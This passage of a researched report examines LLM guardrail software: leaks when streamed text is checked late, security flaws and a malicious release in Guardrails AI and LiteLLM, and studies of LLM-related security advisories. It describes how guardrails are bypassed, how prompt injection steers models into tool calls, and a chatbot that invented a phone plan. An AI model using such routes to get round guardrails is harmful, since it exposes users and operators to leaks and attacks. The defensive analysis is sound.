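Of these responses, only holding text back until it passes the check keeps a violation the detector recognises from reaching the user, though part of the violation may already have passed in an earlier chunk. Akka's *How do you apply a guardrail to a response* describes a commercial product that groups tokens into units and checks each unit before releasing it, much as NeMo does with `stream_first` off. A developer using the Agents SDK could put a similar filter between the SDK and the user's screen.

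A more selective version would hold back only suspicious passages. *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time*, a feature request for the AI module of the website software Drupal, proposes patterns that mark where buffering should start and stop. In a bank's chat, the software might let ordinary words through, hold back a long run of digits and release it once the check has ruled out an account number. This would remove most of the delay, but it can't help with bad advice or abuse, because these have no recognisable first character at which to start buffering.

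By default, NeMo sends text before checking it and stops midway if a check fails, which limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Trigger.dev's *OpenAI Agents SDK for Python guardrails* includes an example that monitors streamed text from the SDK. When text is sent before it is checked, the spacing of the checks determines how much gets out. *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026) observes that larger chunks make checks better but expose more text, so no setting is best for both. When text is checked first, larger chunks make the user wait longer instead.

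An application can also withdraw text it has already shown. *everruns-core 0.9.0*, a library for running agents, sends text normally until a guardrail finds a violation, then signals the user's program to discard the whole message and display a replacement. The checks run on every batch of new text, and a slow one would hold up the stream, so a model can't be used as the judge. The library also avoids storing the model's original text when there is a violation. An application that kept it might send it back to the model in the next turn or show it again when the user reloads the page.

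Withdrawing text that has already been sent may still work when the recipient is a person. In the NeMo example, the account number is about 90 words into the answer, so someone reading at 240 words a minute would take more than 20 seconds to reach it, while the verdict arrives after 4.5 seconds. An application that removed the text at once would often do so before the customer got that far, although a reader can notice a long number sooner. tianpan.co also recommends showing the user that something has been removed. Withdrawal is nearly useless if the recipient is a program that acts on each piece as it arrives, or if the application reads the answer aloud.

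Some products only report the guardrail's result. The gateway company Portkey streams the complete answer, then sends the result in an extra message after the marker that ends the stream. The application can use it to try again, switch to another model or show a warning. To receive that message, a developer has to turn off strict compatibility with OpenAI's format. Otherwise, the guardrail still runs, but the stream doesn't include its result. A program that stops reading at the end marker would also miss the message.

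Streaming also limits what a guardrail can do after a check fails. Guardrails AI, which makes another open-source guardrail library, warns that some of the library's usual actions on failure aren't available for streamed answers. For example, replacing the whole answer makes little sense once the user has seen part of it.

The easiest response is to document the limit without changing the software. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* does this for the company's separate Guardrails library. It labels blocking, the default, "safe" and streaming "fast", and warns that with streaming, offending content "may briefly appear" before the guardrails react. It recommends streaming only for low-risk applications where speed matters. The page makes the tradeoff clear to developers, although "briefly" is optimistic because the text disappears only if the application removes it.

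Documentation protects only people who read it, and it has no regression tests to catch mistakes. For example, OpenAI's JavaScript documentation for the Agents SDK shows an input guardrail that should stop a support bot from doing maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so it blocks everything except homework. OpenAI's guide to guardrails and human review has the correct version.

### Why a documented limit seldom becomes an advisory

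If output guardrails are documented as running after the agent has finished, maintainers have little reason to call that timing a vulnerability. But LiteLLM's filters did not run as documented. In both cases, the user of a streaming chatbot may see the same forbidden text.

A security advisory is also a poor fit, because the late output check in the Agents SDK is part of the design and there is no safe version to list. Operators fix the problem by changing a setting or writing a filter, and a vulnerability scanner can't detect whether they have done either.

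OpenAI asks users to report SDK bugs and request features in GitHub's public issues, and to report vulnerabilities through the separate procedure in its security policy. Someone who discovers that the behaviour is documented will probably open an issue or not report it. OpenAI no longer accepts pull requests from outsiders, so a user in rach's position today could describe the problem but not submit a fix.

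A documented setting can still count as a weakness, because the CWE list has an entry for insecure defaults, CWE-1188. NeMo's setting that sends text before checking it may qualify, particularly because the error message leads operators to it without a warning. But NVIDIA could answer that the configuration guide explains the risk where it describes the setting. A reporter would have a stronger case where the documentation contradicts itself. For example, OpenAI's guide says output is checked before it leaves the system, but the SDK's documentation says the check runs after the agent has finished.

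An application built on the SDK may have a vulnerability even if the SDK does not. If a bank promises customers that it checks every answer for personal data before showing it, but its developers stream answers before checking them, the flaw is in the bank's private code. Such flaws usually have no public advisory or CVE record.

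## Guardrails AI and LiteLLM: security flaws in the guardrail software itself

A guardrail can meet all four conditions and still endanger the application that runs it. A flaw in its own code can let an attacker run programs on the server or read the passwords stored there.

A guardrail adds to a program's attack surface, the places where an outsider can reach it, because it has to read text from strangers. Many products also run checks that operators write, or install ready-made ones from a shared catalogue. A guardrail in a gateway also sits beside valuable secrets. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* lists what an attacker who controls a LiteLLM server can reach, including the master key that administers the gateway, the database password, the keys to every configured model provider and the text of every conversation. LiteLLM encrypts provider keys in its database, but the key that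 decrypts them is on the same server.

An attacker who controls the gateway could also change the model's answers on their way back to the application. They could insert a harmful tool call directly, without needing a prompt injection to make the model produce it. By contrast, CVE-2026-12797, the flaw that made LiteLLM skip its keyword filter, did not give attackers control of the server.

### Two ways to run a stranger's code in Guardrails AI

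Guardrails AI is a Python library whose checks are called validators. Developers can list validators in a RAIL file, which uses an XML-based format that the company behind the library invented for checking model output. For example, a developer who wants short answers could list a length validator with a maximum of 500.

HiddenLayer's *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024), an advisory from an AI security company, explains that the library passed some of these values to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as a program. Running "500" as a program just gives the number 500. But the same function will run any other Python expression, including one that deletes files. In outline, with a safer alternative:

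```
# Unsafe: whatever the file contains runs as Python
value = eval(text_from_file)

# Safer: accept a plain value and reject everything else
value = read_number_text_or_list(text_from_file)
```

An attacker would have to get a developer to load a malicious file, perhaps by recommending it on a forum. The attacker's code would then run on the developer's machine.

The flaw was assigned the identifier CVE-2024-45858. HiddenLayer lists versions 0.2.9 to 0.5.0 as affected, while GitLab's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024) includes every version from 0.2.9 until the fix in 0.5.10. GitLab's range is safer to follow, because HiddenLayer's may end at the last version its researcher tested.

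HiddenLayer first contacted the project's administrators on July 8, 2024, and eight days later someone replied with an email address for the report. HiddenLayer's timeline then has no entries until September 6, when it made a final attempt shortly before the planned disclosure and the project replied the same day. It is unclear which side was responsible for the gap, but a working address for security reports could have prevented most of the delay. The project released the fix 11 days after replying, on September 17, and HiddenLayer published the details on September 18.

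RAIL files had another flaw that year. GitLab's *CVE-2024-6961* (2024) describes how a RAIL file from an outside source could exploit a feature of XML to leak the contents of other files on the machine. The record appeared in July, two months before the release that fixed the `eval` flaw. Both flaws were dangerous because the library treated a configuration file as though the developer had written it.

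CVE-2026-31233 is a flaw in how Guardrails AI installs extra validators from the Guardrails Hub, the company's online catalogue of add-ons. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026), the installer downloads a manifest, a file that describes the add-on, and runs a script that the manifest names without first checking the script's location. Anyone able to publish a malicious add-on to the Hub could therefore run code on the machine of everyone who installed it.

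Checking the script's location would stop a manifest from pointing to another file on the machine, but an attacker could still put the harmful script inside the add-on. Dropping installation scripts would help more, but a validator is code that runs inside the application, so a malicious one could run its harmful code when first used. The Hub would therefore still need to control who can publish and do some review of what they publish. Developers can also install add-ons on a machine that holds no production passwords and inspect them there.

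The severity score of 9.8 is somewhat too high because it is based on an attack that needs no action from another person, but the victim has to install the add-on. Counting that step lowers the exploitability term from about 3.89 to 2.84 and the score to 8.8.

It is also unclear which versions are safe. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) shows that MITRE reserved the number on March 9, 2026 and published the record on May 12. The record covers versions up to 0.6.7, but Guardrails AI had already reached 0.10.0 by then. In mid-June, GitLab still reported no available solution. A scanner that follows GitLab's range would not flag 0.10.0, even though nobody has publicly confirmed that the newer versions are safe.

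### The malicious release of May 11, 2026

CVE-2026-45758 resulted from a malicious release, not a programming mistake at Guardrails AI. At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on May 11, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the library, 0.10.1, on PyPI, the public site from which Python developers install packages. According to NVD, security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project.

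The two-hour figure has outside support from SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026), a running report on the wider attack. An update at about 03:05 UTC on May 12 (8:05 p.m. Pacific time on May 11) named version 0.10.1.

Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* compared the malicious release with version 0.10.0 and found about 15 added lines in a single file. The added code ran whenever an application loaded the library, and on Linux it downloaded and started a second program. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) describes software that steals credentials and uses them to spread to every package it can reach, and attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. Guardrails AI was one of many targets. Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI* reports that the group published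 more than 400 malicious versions of 172 packages within five hours.

According to Gurucul's summary of the project's own explanation, the attacker stole an employee's GitHub access token and used it to start automated workflows in several of the company's repositories. These workflows had access to the secrets needed to publish packages, and the attacker used those secrets to upload version 0.10.1.

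Eight months earlier, PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) had already reported that attackers were altering workflows in many repositories to steal stored PyPI tokens. Projects can replace stored tokens with short-lived ones that the build system requests for each release. This limits how long a stolen token works, but Hackread reports that TeamPCP hijacked these short-lived tokens too.

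Code review and regression tests would not have stopped the release, because the attacker did not need to change the reviewed source code. The copy of version 0.10.0 on GitHub remained clean. Users could have protected themselves by pinning the version number in their configuration or by waiting a few days before installing new releases. But waiting also delays security fixes, so operators need a way to make exceptions.

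CIRCL's *GHSA-XMPW-2VMM-P4P6* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, tells anyone who installed version 0.10.1 to treat the machine as potentially compromised and replace every credential accessible from it. Installing a clean version does not protect credentials that were already stolen. The company also announced it would invalidate all API keys for the Hub on May 13.

The advisory reports no requests from the malicious version to Guardrails AI's own servers and no evidence that user data left through the company's systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the malicious code fetched its second program from an outside domain, and stolen credentials could have gone to other outside servers without appearing in the company's logs.

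The public database OSV published its malicious-package entry less than five hours after the release. GitHub's reviewed advisory followed on May 19 and the CVE record on June 5. A scanner that relied only on CVE numbers would have flagged the release more than three weeks after it came out, too late to prevent an installation, but it could still have found machines that needed new passwords.

NVD recommends upgrading to 0.10.2 or downgrading to 0.10.0, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026) still listed no solution in June. GitLab's list of advisories for the library also has a second entry for the malware, but its text describes an attack on charting packages that took place eight days later.

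### LiteLLM's sandbox for custom guardrails

LiteLLM lets an administrator write a guardrail as a short Python function that allows, blocks or changes text. LiteLLM's *Custom Code Guardrail* describes the code as running in a sandbox, an environment that should prevent a program from reaching anything outside it. The administrator can send the function and a sample text to a test page on the gateway before switching the guardrail on.

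Python is hard to sandbox because code can reach a machine's files, network and other programs in so many ways. LiteLLM's test page searched submitted code for forbidden words and rejected any code that contained one. Word matching is the simplest kind of detector, and it can fail on programs as it does on chat messages, because a program can do something forbidden without containing a forbidden word.

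On February 13, 2026, the German security company X41 D-Sec found a way to escape the sandbox. The escaped code ran as root in LiteLLM's standard Docker image, which gave it full control of the container.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) points out that, by default, only someone with an administrator's credential can reach the test page. An administrator already controls the gateway, but the escape extends that control to the server it runs on, including the secrets held there. Some operators also leave the master key at an example value from the documentation, which anyone can guess.

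Obsidian Security found that ordinary users could also get in before version 1.82.0, because a separate flaw let them create a key that opened administrator-only pages. This helps explain GitLab's severity score of 8.8, which assumes the attacker has only an ordinary account. For the later affected versions, the score would fall to 7.2 if the attacker needed administrator rights.

### From X41's report to a complete fix

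BerriAI, which develops LiteLLM, acknowledged X41's report on February 18 and expected to have a fix by the end of the following week. X41 asked about progress on March 20. Four days later, an email to LiteLLM's technical contact bounced. X41 then notified a private mailing list for Linux distributions, which limits how long its members may keep a flaw secret. BerriAI acknowledged the report twice more, and on April 6 it asked X41 to resubmit it through GitHub.

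X41 published its advisory on April 8, when the secrecy period ended. Vervier (2026) posted it to the public oss-security mailing list as *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM*, with a working demonstration but no CVE number or patched version. The section on workarounds introduced a list of mitigations, but the list was missing. Solar Designer (2026) pointed this out in an April 10 reply, *Re*, and copied the missing text from X41's website. It advised operators to block the test page, keep the master key from ordinary users, block access to the management interface from untrusted networks and stop running LiteLLM as root. The omission was probably a copying error, but for more than a day, readers of the mailing list had a working attack and no instructions for defending against it.

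MITRE reserved and published CVE-2026-40217 later on April 10 (*CVE-2026-40217*, 2026). LiteLLM merged the decisive fix on April 15, about seven weeks after its original estimate, and released it in v1.83.10-stable on April 22. The fix replaced LiteLLM's custom sandbox with RestrictedPython, an existing library that allows only a subset of Python.

LiteLLM had already partly fixed the problem. Obsidian Security reported related flaws on February 19, and five days later LiteLLM merged a change that required administrator rights for every page that runs guardrail code. The word list could still be bypassed, so X41 was right that no patch for the escape existed, but operators who had installed version 1.82.0 were safer than the advisory suggested.

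Obsidian Security had also found that the pages administrators use to save a guardrail for live traffic did not apply even the word list, so the test page had stronger checks than the live system. Obsidian filed this finding under X41's CVE number, but what appears to be the same flaw later received its own number, CVE-2026-59821. LiteLLM had fixed the flaw in version 1.82.0, months before the CVE record appeared in July.

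GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) rates that flaw 4.7 (medium). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026), from Spain's national cyber security institute, lists scores of 7.2 (high) under CVSS version 3 and 2.1 (low) under version 4. The formula's result rises from 4.7 to 7.2 when the scorer changes the damage from limited to high. The higher rating is easier to defend because the attacker can run any code and read the gateway's secrets.

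Attackers noticed the flaw quickly. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* analysed traffic to honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, which received 569 requests to the test page between April 15 and May 24. The first arrived on the day LiteLLM merged the fix, a week before the stable release. Of these requests, 520 only checked whether a guessed key worked and the page ran code. Zenity Labs replayed two of the more serious attempts against a vulnerable version in its lab, and both escaped the sandbox.

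These figures show that people were searching for vulnerable gateways, but not how many they broke into. The attackers relied on guessed keys, so an operator with a strong master key would have been safe from this campaign even before upgrading.

The records still disagree slightly about which version is safe. The text of OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2601* (2026) gives 1.83.11, but its list of affected versions ends at 1.83.9 and marks 1.83.10 as fixed. Obsidian Security advises installing v1.83.14-stable or later, which is newer than both and also fixes the flaws that gave ordinary users administrator access. In July, the copy of *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM* (2026) on X41 D-Sec's own website still listed the CVE number and patched versions as "TBD".

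### Credentials in the guardrail log

Guardrails can also expose secrets without any attacker. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (March 18, 2026) describes a fault in how the gateway logged the results of custom guardrails. While LiteLLM handles a request, it keeps the request's headers in memory, including the Authorization header, which contains the API key or other credential that identifies the sender.

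If a custom guardrail returned the whole request instead of a short result, LiteLLM logged all of it, including the headers. For example, if a bank's guardrail removed account numbers from a request and returned the edited version, the log would still show the sender's key from the headers in plain text.

Administrators could see these keys in LiteLLM's spending records. If the company also sent traffic traces to a monitoring system, anyone with access to that system might see them too. The fault did not let outsiders into the gateway, and it affected only operators whose guardrails returned this data. LiteLLM's developers still rated its severity high, which is reasonable because companies often give more people access to monitoring than to production passwords. The developers do not know how long the fault existed.

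Version 1.82.3 fixes the logging but can't remove keys from records that other systems have already stored, so LiteLLM advises operators to check old logs and replace any credentials that may have appeared in them.

### Removing a fault and improving a detector

A developer can test the logging fix by sending a request with an invented key in its header, using a guardrail that returns the whole request, and searching every log for the key. If the key is absent, real keys won't leak this way either, because the logging code handles all keys the same way. Similarly, once the library stops passing file contents to `eval`, no expression can run through that call, however it is written.

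Retraining a detector such as Prompt Guard can reduce its errors but not eliminate them, and some verdicts may get worse without anyone noticing. Replacing `eval` may break old RAIL files that relied on real Python expressions, but the developer gets an error and can correct the file.

| Case | Cause | Remedy | Safe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-45858 | Guardrails AI ran values from a file as code | Correct how the library reads the file | 0.5.10 |
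| CVE-2026-31233 | Guardrails AI's installer ran a script named by an add-on | None published | None listed |
| CVE-2026-45758 | An attacker stole publishing credentials | Withdraw the release and replace credentials | 0.10.2 or 0.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-40217 | LiteLLM relied on a word list to contain code | Replace the sandbox | 1.83.10 |
| Logging incident | LiteLLM copied request headers into logs | Remove them before logging | 1.82.3 |

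LiteLLM's sandbox falls between the two. RestrictedPython limits what the code can do, which is a more lasting repair than adding X41's tricks to the list of forbidden words. That would only have tuned a detector, and the next researcher could have looked for another trick. But tests can confirm only that known escapes fail, not that no others exist, so the advice against running LiteLLM as root is still worth following after the upgrade.

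Operators can also run custom checks in a separate container with no provider keys and no general network access, since a check usually only needs to receive text and return a verdict. An attacker who took over that container could read the texts sent to it and falsify verdicts, but could not collect the company's passwords there. The gateway itself can't be isolated in the same way because it needs the provider keys.

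## What published security advisories record

GitHub keeps security advisories in one database and a common format, which makes them the easiest public source for counting flaws in LLM software. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 and labelled 100 of them by hand. They wanted to know whether the usual labels capture what is different about software built around a language model. They did not count guardrail advisories separately, but these advisories, such as n8n's, go into the same database with the same fields.

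### A search by keyword

The database has no field that marks an advisory as concerning an LLM, so finding these advisories required a keyword search. The keywords included general terms such as "llm", "gpt" and "embeddings", companies and models such as "openai" and "claude", and tools such as "langchain" and "ollama". The 295 matching advisories covered 133 packages, which are the units of software that developers install from public registries.

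The researchers then read each package's documentation. They found that 84 packages, including LiteLLM, exist mainly to run or coordinate language models. These packages had 226 advisories. Another 16, including n8n, work without a model but often appear alongside one, and these had 34 advisories. The remaining 33 packages had little to do with LLMs. Their 35 advisories, about 12% of the matches, were false alarms, so the researchers left them out when they drew their sample of 100.

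It is harder to tell how many relevant advisories the search missed, because nobody read the ones that did not match. n8n's guardrail advisory came out in February 2026, just after the study period, but it can still be used to test the keywords. OSV's copy mentions n8n, a workflow, an end user, the Guardrail node and its default instructions, but not a language model, a prompt or an AI company. Neither that copy nor VulnCheck's later description of the flaw contains any of the keywords that Shifat and colleagues give as examples.

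The search would therefore probably have missed this advisory. However, the paper gives only examples of its keywords, so the full list could include "guardrail" or "n8n". The matched packages include n8n, but a different n8n advisory that mentioned OpenAI or LangChain would explain that just as well.

A keyword search would easily have found LiteLLM's broken keyword filter because the product's name contains "llm". That flaw was a mismatched label in ordinary code and had nothing to do with how a model behaves. n8n's flaw, by contrast, let a user get past instructions written for a model. Keyword searches are much more reliable for finding products that advertise their use of AI than for finding flaws that depend on a model.

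The researchers could estimate how many relevant advisories their search missed by reading a random sample of those that didn't match. GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, more than five times its usual monthly output, according to its *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records*. That implies roughly 300 in a normal month, or about 4,000 over the 13 months of the study. If someone read 300 of the 3,700 that didn't match and found nothing relevant, the search probably missed no more than about 37 relevant advisories, or 1% of the 3,700.

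### Familiar mistakes in new software

The 295 advisories list 99 CWE types. Code injection (CWE-94), in which a program runs outside text as code, is the most common and appears 24 times. Command injection (CWE-77) and unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), in which a program rebuilds objects from data it should not trust, appear 22 times each. Operating system command injection (CWE-78), a narrower type of command injection, and cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which an attacker's script runs in another person's browser, appear 19 times each. All of these mistakes are much older than LLMs. Guardrails AI made a similar mistake in 2024, when its library ran values from a file as Python.

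Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of new weakness types at the level of code, but their method makes this result likely because advisory writers choose from an existing list. Until MITRE adds a suitable entry, they will file even a completely new kind of mistake under the closest existing one.

The study also counts severity and fixes by registry. These counts add up to 296, presumably because one advisory covers packages in two registries. Of the 296 entries, 59 (20%) had no fix when the researchers collected the data. The share was about 19% for both Python's PyPI and JavaScript's npm, but 10 of the 22 entries for Go had no fix. PyPI supplied 55% of all entries, which is unsurprising because so much AI software is written in Python. By comparison, Python packages made up 17% of the advisories reviewed in 2025, according to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*.

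### What a correct label leaves out

One advisory in the study concerns spacy-llm, a library that connects language models to a text-processing tool. The library builds prompts by filling in gaps in templates, and a flaw in how it handled those templates let an attacker run code on the server. The advisory correctly labels the flaw CWE-94, from which a developer can see what kind of mistake to repair.

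The same label would fit a website that fills in email templates unsafely. It gives no hint that, in spacy-llm, the dangerous text can arrive through a prompt or through something a model has written. Other advisories in the study describe a longer route, in which an attacker's text influences the model, the model chooses the input for a tool, and the tool passes that input to the operating system:

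```
outside text -> prompt -> model's output -> tool input -> command

^

the CWE label describes this step
```

An operator who can't upgrade yet needs to know how an attacker's text reaches the faulty code. If the text has to pass through a model, she could limit the tools that the model can call, but that wouldn't stop an attacker who can reach the code directly. A developer who fixes the code itself may not need to know the route, because the fix works however the text gets there.

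GitHub's records have fields for the affected versions, severity, weakness type, dates, references and credits, but none for a model's role in the flaw. Some maintainers describe it in the free text, but it is easy to leave out, as happened in n8n's advisory. A yes-or-no field could record whether an attack depends on a model processing the attacker's text. Researchers could then search for these flaws without guessing which words the maintainer used, though maintainers would sometimes fill in the field wrongly, as they sometimes choose the wrong CWE.

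### Risk categories for 100 advisories

To capture the missing information, Shifat and colleagues drew 100 advisories at random from the 260 that affected packages in the first two groups. Two researchers independently assigned each one to the categories in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for LLM applications. An advisory could belong to several categories, and 37 did. The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's counts:

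| OWASP category | Advisories out of 100 | Plausible share |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 | 35–54% |
| Excessive agency | 20 | 13–29% |
| Prompt injection | 18 | 12–27% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 | 11–26% |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 | 11–26% |
| Improper output handling | 12 | 7–20% |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 | 3–14% |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 | 0–5% |
| System prompt leakage | 0 | 0–4% |
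| Misinformation | 0 | 0–4% |

For prompt injection, *p* is 0.18 and *n* is 100. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, uses *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) = (0.199 ± 0.078) ÷ 1.038

This gives an interval of about 12% to 27%. For the 260 advisories alone, it narrows to about 13% to 25%, because the researchers read more than a third of them. Supply chain is clearly the largest category in both cases, but the order of the next four could easily change with another sample. Neither interval accounts for labelling errors or advisories that the keyword search missed.

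The two researchers' labels agreed closely even before they discussed their differences. Cohen's kappa was 0.76, and Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.95. The two figures differ because most answers were "no": applying ten categories to 100 advisories takes 1,000 decisions, and the final set contains only 136 labels. If the kappa figure covers all the decisions together, it corresponds to about 56 disagreements, which is a small share of 1,000 decisions but a lot compared with 136 labels.

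The 44% for supply chain is less alarming than it sounds. OWASP defines the category as risks from compromised models, data, tools or dependencies, which suggests incidents like the malicious release of Guardrails AI. But the researchers also counted ordinary flaws in components that other software depends on, including six cases of missing authentication. GitHub's database consists largely of advisories about such components, so a high share was almost inevitable.

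"Excessive agency" means that a model has more permissions or freedom to act than it should. Of the 18 prompt injection advisories, 10 also involved excessive agency, 10 involved improper output handling, and 7 involved both, so 13 involved at least one of the two. This suggests that prompt injection usually gets an advisory when the model's output can cause something else to happen, such as a command running on a server. n8n's advisory looks unusual because it describes only a bypass.

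Shifat and colleagues suggest that the two empty categories may reflect reporting habits. That seems right, especially for misinformation. In Robust Intelligence's test, a chatbot offered a phone plan that didn't exist and NVIDIA's fact check didn't block the answer, but few people would think to request a CVE number for a false statement like that.

### Fifty vulnerabilities in popular projects

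For *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu first selected 89 popular open-source applications that would be largely useless without an LLM, along with three frameworks for running models on one's own hardware. They then looked up the projects' advisories and found 50 published by June 2025, 21 for the applications and 29 for the frameworks.

This method finds an advisory regardless of its wording. But it would have missed n8n's, because n8n works without a model and so falls outside the study's definition. The 21 application advisories came from only ten projects. The other 79 apparently had none, which could mean that their code was safe or that nobody had looked for flaws.

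The applications mostly had flaws that are common in websites. The most common, with six advisories, was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chooses. The frameworks had more crashes, memory errors and flaws that let attackers run code. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues classified only three of the application flaws as specific to LLMs. All three came from missing access checks that exposed keys, tokens or private chats, and none involved a guardrail.

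Gomez-Rangel and colleagues disagree with Shifat and colleagues about how well CWE covers this software. Fifteen of the 29 framework advisories had no CWE label, and Gomez-Rangel and colleagues argue that several involved features specific to LLMs, such as prompt caching, that don't fit the existing types. The missing labels are weak evidence for this, since maintainers may have left the field blank in some cases. They acknowledge that some of the memory errors would fit existing types, and a request that exhausts a server's resources fits CWE-400 or CWE-770, both among the ten most common in the later study. Still, Shifat and colleagues counted labels, so they could have overlooked some unusual flaws in advisories that had none.

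*Security in the Wild* also reports that flaws lasted an average of 234 days in applications (median 41) and 504 days in frameworks (median 398.5). These figures run from the release of the first affected version to the release of the fix, so they include the time before anyone knew about the flaw and don't measure how quickly maintainers responded. Where an advisory gave no starting version, the researchers counted from the project's first release. n8n's advisory lists every version before 2.10.0 as affected, so this method would date the flaw to years before the Guardrails node existed.

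Four of the 50 flaws had no patch. For one of them, the maintainers of the popular framework vLLM had decided a patch was unnecessary because the flaw affected only an uncommon setup or an old engine version that was no longer the default. Some of the 59 unfixed entries in the larger study may have similar explanations. The paper also describes a token leak in the application anything-llm as unpatched in one place and patched in another.

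### CWE-1427, a weakness type for prompts

MITRE added CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, to its list of software weaknesses on November 19, 2024, after Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian proposed it. The entry covers software that builds prompts from outside data in such a way that the model cannot distinguish users' text from the developer's instructions. MITRE classes this flaw as a form of command injection, CWE-77, so an advisory that labels a prompt injection CWE-77 is correct but less specific than it could be.

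The new type, CWE-1427, is narrower than its title suggests. MITRE warns that jailbreaks might need a different label, as might prompts built from third-party sources that the software should not have trusted. The second exception could exclude instructions hidden in web pages or emails, one of the main reasons people worry about prompt injection. MITRE also lists guardrails among the remedies, and none of its examples involves a guardrail that failed. A vulnerable model judge fits both CWE-1427, because of how its prompt is built, and CWE-693, because it is a protection that doesn't work.

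MITRE rates removing misleading or dangerous characters from users' input as highly effective. That rating is doubtful because, according to the same entry, an attacker can write the instructions in plain language.

Few records use the label. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 19. The newest dates from August 2026, more than a year and a half after MITRE introduced the label. At least four concern Salesforce products. One early record, from February 2025, describes the theft of a private issue's contents from GitLab. The page of the same name on vuln.today, another tracker, lists 17, including a flaw in how an installer searches for its files. The label on that record may be a typing error for CWE-427, which covers search paths.

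The study by Shifat and colleagues suggests that many more flaws could carry the CWE-1427 label. The low end of its range for prompt injection, 12%, would mean about 31 cases among the 260 advisories in 13 months. In the study's sample, the most common CWE labels on prompt injection advisories were CWE-77, with five, and cross-site scripting, with four. The paper lists every pairing that occurred at least four times, and CWE-1427 isn't in the list, so at most three of the 18 prompt injection advisories used it. The comparison with GCVE is rough because OWASP's category is broader than MITRE's and some advisories have no CVE record.

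One of the 19 records comes close to a guardrail bypass. In March 2026, Spain's INCIBE published a record of a flaw in the chatbot Millie that let users obtain prohibited information and use the bot for unrelated tasks. The record describes evading restrictions learned in training, which is a jailbreak, so according to MITRE's note it may have needed a different label. The flaw scored 8.7 under CVSS 4.0, compared with 6.3 for n8n's bypass, because INCIBE assumed high damage to confidentiality, while n8n's scorer assumed limited damage to integrity.

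### Delays before GitHub reviews an advisory

GitHub's staff have not reviewed most of the advisories in its database. In *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) counted 288,604 advisories up to August 21, 2025, of which GitHub had reviewed 23,563, or 8.2%. Many of the rest don't concern packages that GitHub supports, so they are not all waiting for a review. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for warning developers about vulnerable dependencies, relies on reviewed advisories. Review also links an advisory to particular packages. Shifat and colleagues needed that link to sort their matches, so their data probably come from the reviewed advisories.

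About a quarter of the reviewed advisories came from the project's own maintainers, and two-thirds came from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Since GitHub finished importing that database's old records in June 2022, it has reviewed maintainers' advisories a median of 0.45 days after publication and those from the database a median of 0.84 days after. It reviewed 95% of maintainers' advisories within five days, but only 78% of those from the database.

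The median delay after a fix is released is 2 days on the faster route and 28 days on the slower one. During this time, attackers can study the changed code while many users have had no warning. n8n took the faster route, and GitHub's review has the same timestamp as the advisory's publication, three days after the fix. A flaw that an outsider records in the CVE catalogue, as happened with LiteLLM's keyword filter, is more likely to take the slower route.

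These figures leave out advisories that are still waiting for review. Segal and colleagues also found that 69% of projects with maintainer-written advisories had a security policy, compared with 40% of other projects. A project with many advisories may therefore just be better organised.

To explain the delays, they model review as a queue. New advisories arrive at a rate of λ = 3.413 a day, and GitHub can review μ₁ = 3.433 a day. A share *p* = 0.474 first goes through the government database, which adds an average of 1/μ₂ days, with μ₂ = 0.006. The average time from fix to review is then:

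*T* = 1/(μ₁ − λ) + *p*/μ₂ = 1/0.020 + 0.474/0.006 ≈ 50 + 79 = 129 days

If only 10% of advisories took the detour, the average would fall to about 67 days. The first term depends on a tiny difference between two rates, so 0.3% more arrivals in the queue would double it from 50 days to 100.

The model fits average waits better than typical ones. A queue of this kind with an average wait of 50 days has a median of about 35 (50 × ln 2), while the median for maintainers' advisories was 2 days. A few very late reviews probably account for most of the average. The paper's main statistical check can't reveal this problem because it compares each advisory's place in the order of arrival with its place in the order of review, and those differences average zero whatever order the advisories are reviewed in.

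The model was still right about the risk of extra work. The security company Aviatrix, summarising GitHub's figures, reports that private vulnerability reports rose from about 550 a week in January 2026 to more than 3,000 a week by May. GitHub published more reviewed advisories that month than ever before and still could not keep up. Reviews in 2026 therefore probably take longer than the short times recorded up to August 2025, and counts of recent advisories will miss some that GitHub hasn't reviewed yet.

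## What issue trackers and disclosure leave out

GitHub's review queue delays only advisories that somebody has already written. Many guardrail flaws never get an advisory, and some kinds are left out much more often than others. Because of this selection bias, the record reflects what people tend to report as well as what goes wrong.

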